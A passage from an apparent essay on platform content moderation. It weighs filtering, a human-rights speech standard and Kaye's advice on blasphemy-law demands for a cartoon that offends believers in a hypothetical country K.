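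The requirement to use the least intrusive measure suggests a compromise on the first cartoon, a filter that users can switch on. If 100 people in K would see the cartoon, hiding it satisfies the 70 who object but deprives the 30 who don't. With a filter, the 70 could avoid it and the 30 could still see it. This works for believers who don't want to look at the cartoon, but not for those who believe that it wrongs God whether or not they look at it.

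These believers will see the human-rights answer as one tradition's view of speech overriding theirs. Its defenders can reply that the burdens are unequal, since believers remain free to worship, argue and look away, while a ban stops the cartoonist from making his point to his own neighbours. I find this reply persuasive, but it assumes that silencing someone is worse than letting him insult something sacred, which is part of the disagreement.

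K may also have a blasphemy law. Kaye advises a company that receives a demand under such a law to insist on a written request with a specific legal basis, interpret the request as narrowly as possible, and consider challenging it in court. If the challenge fails, the company may end up hiding the cartoon in K, as it would have done by following the majority. If K has no such law, a company that follows Kaye leaves the cartoon up, while one that follows local norms hides it.
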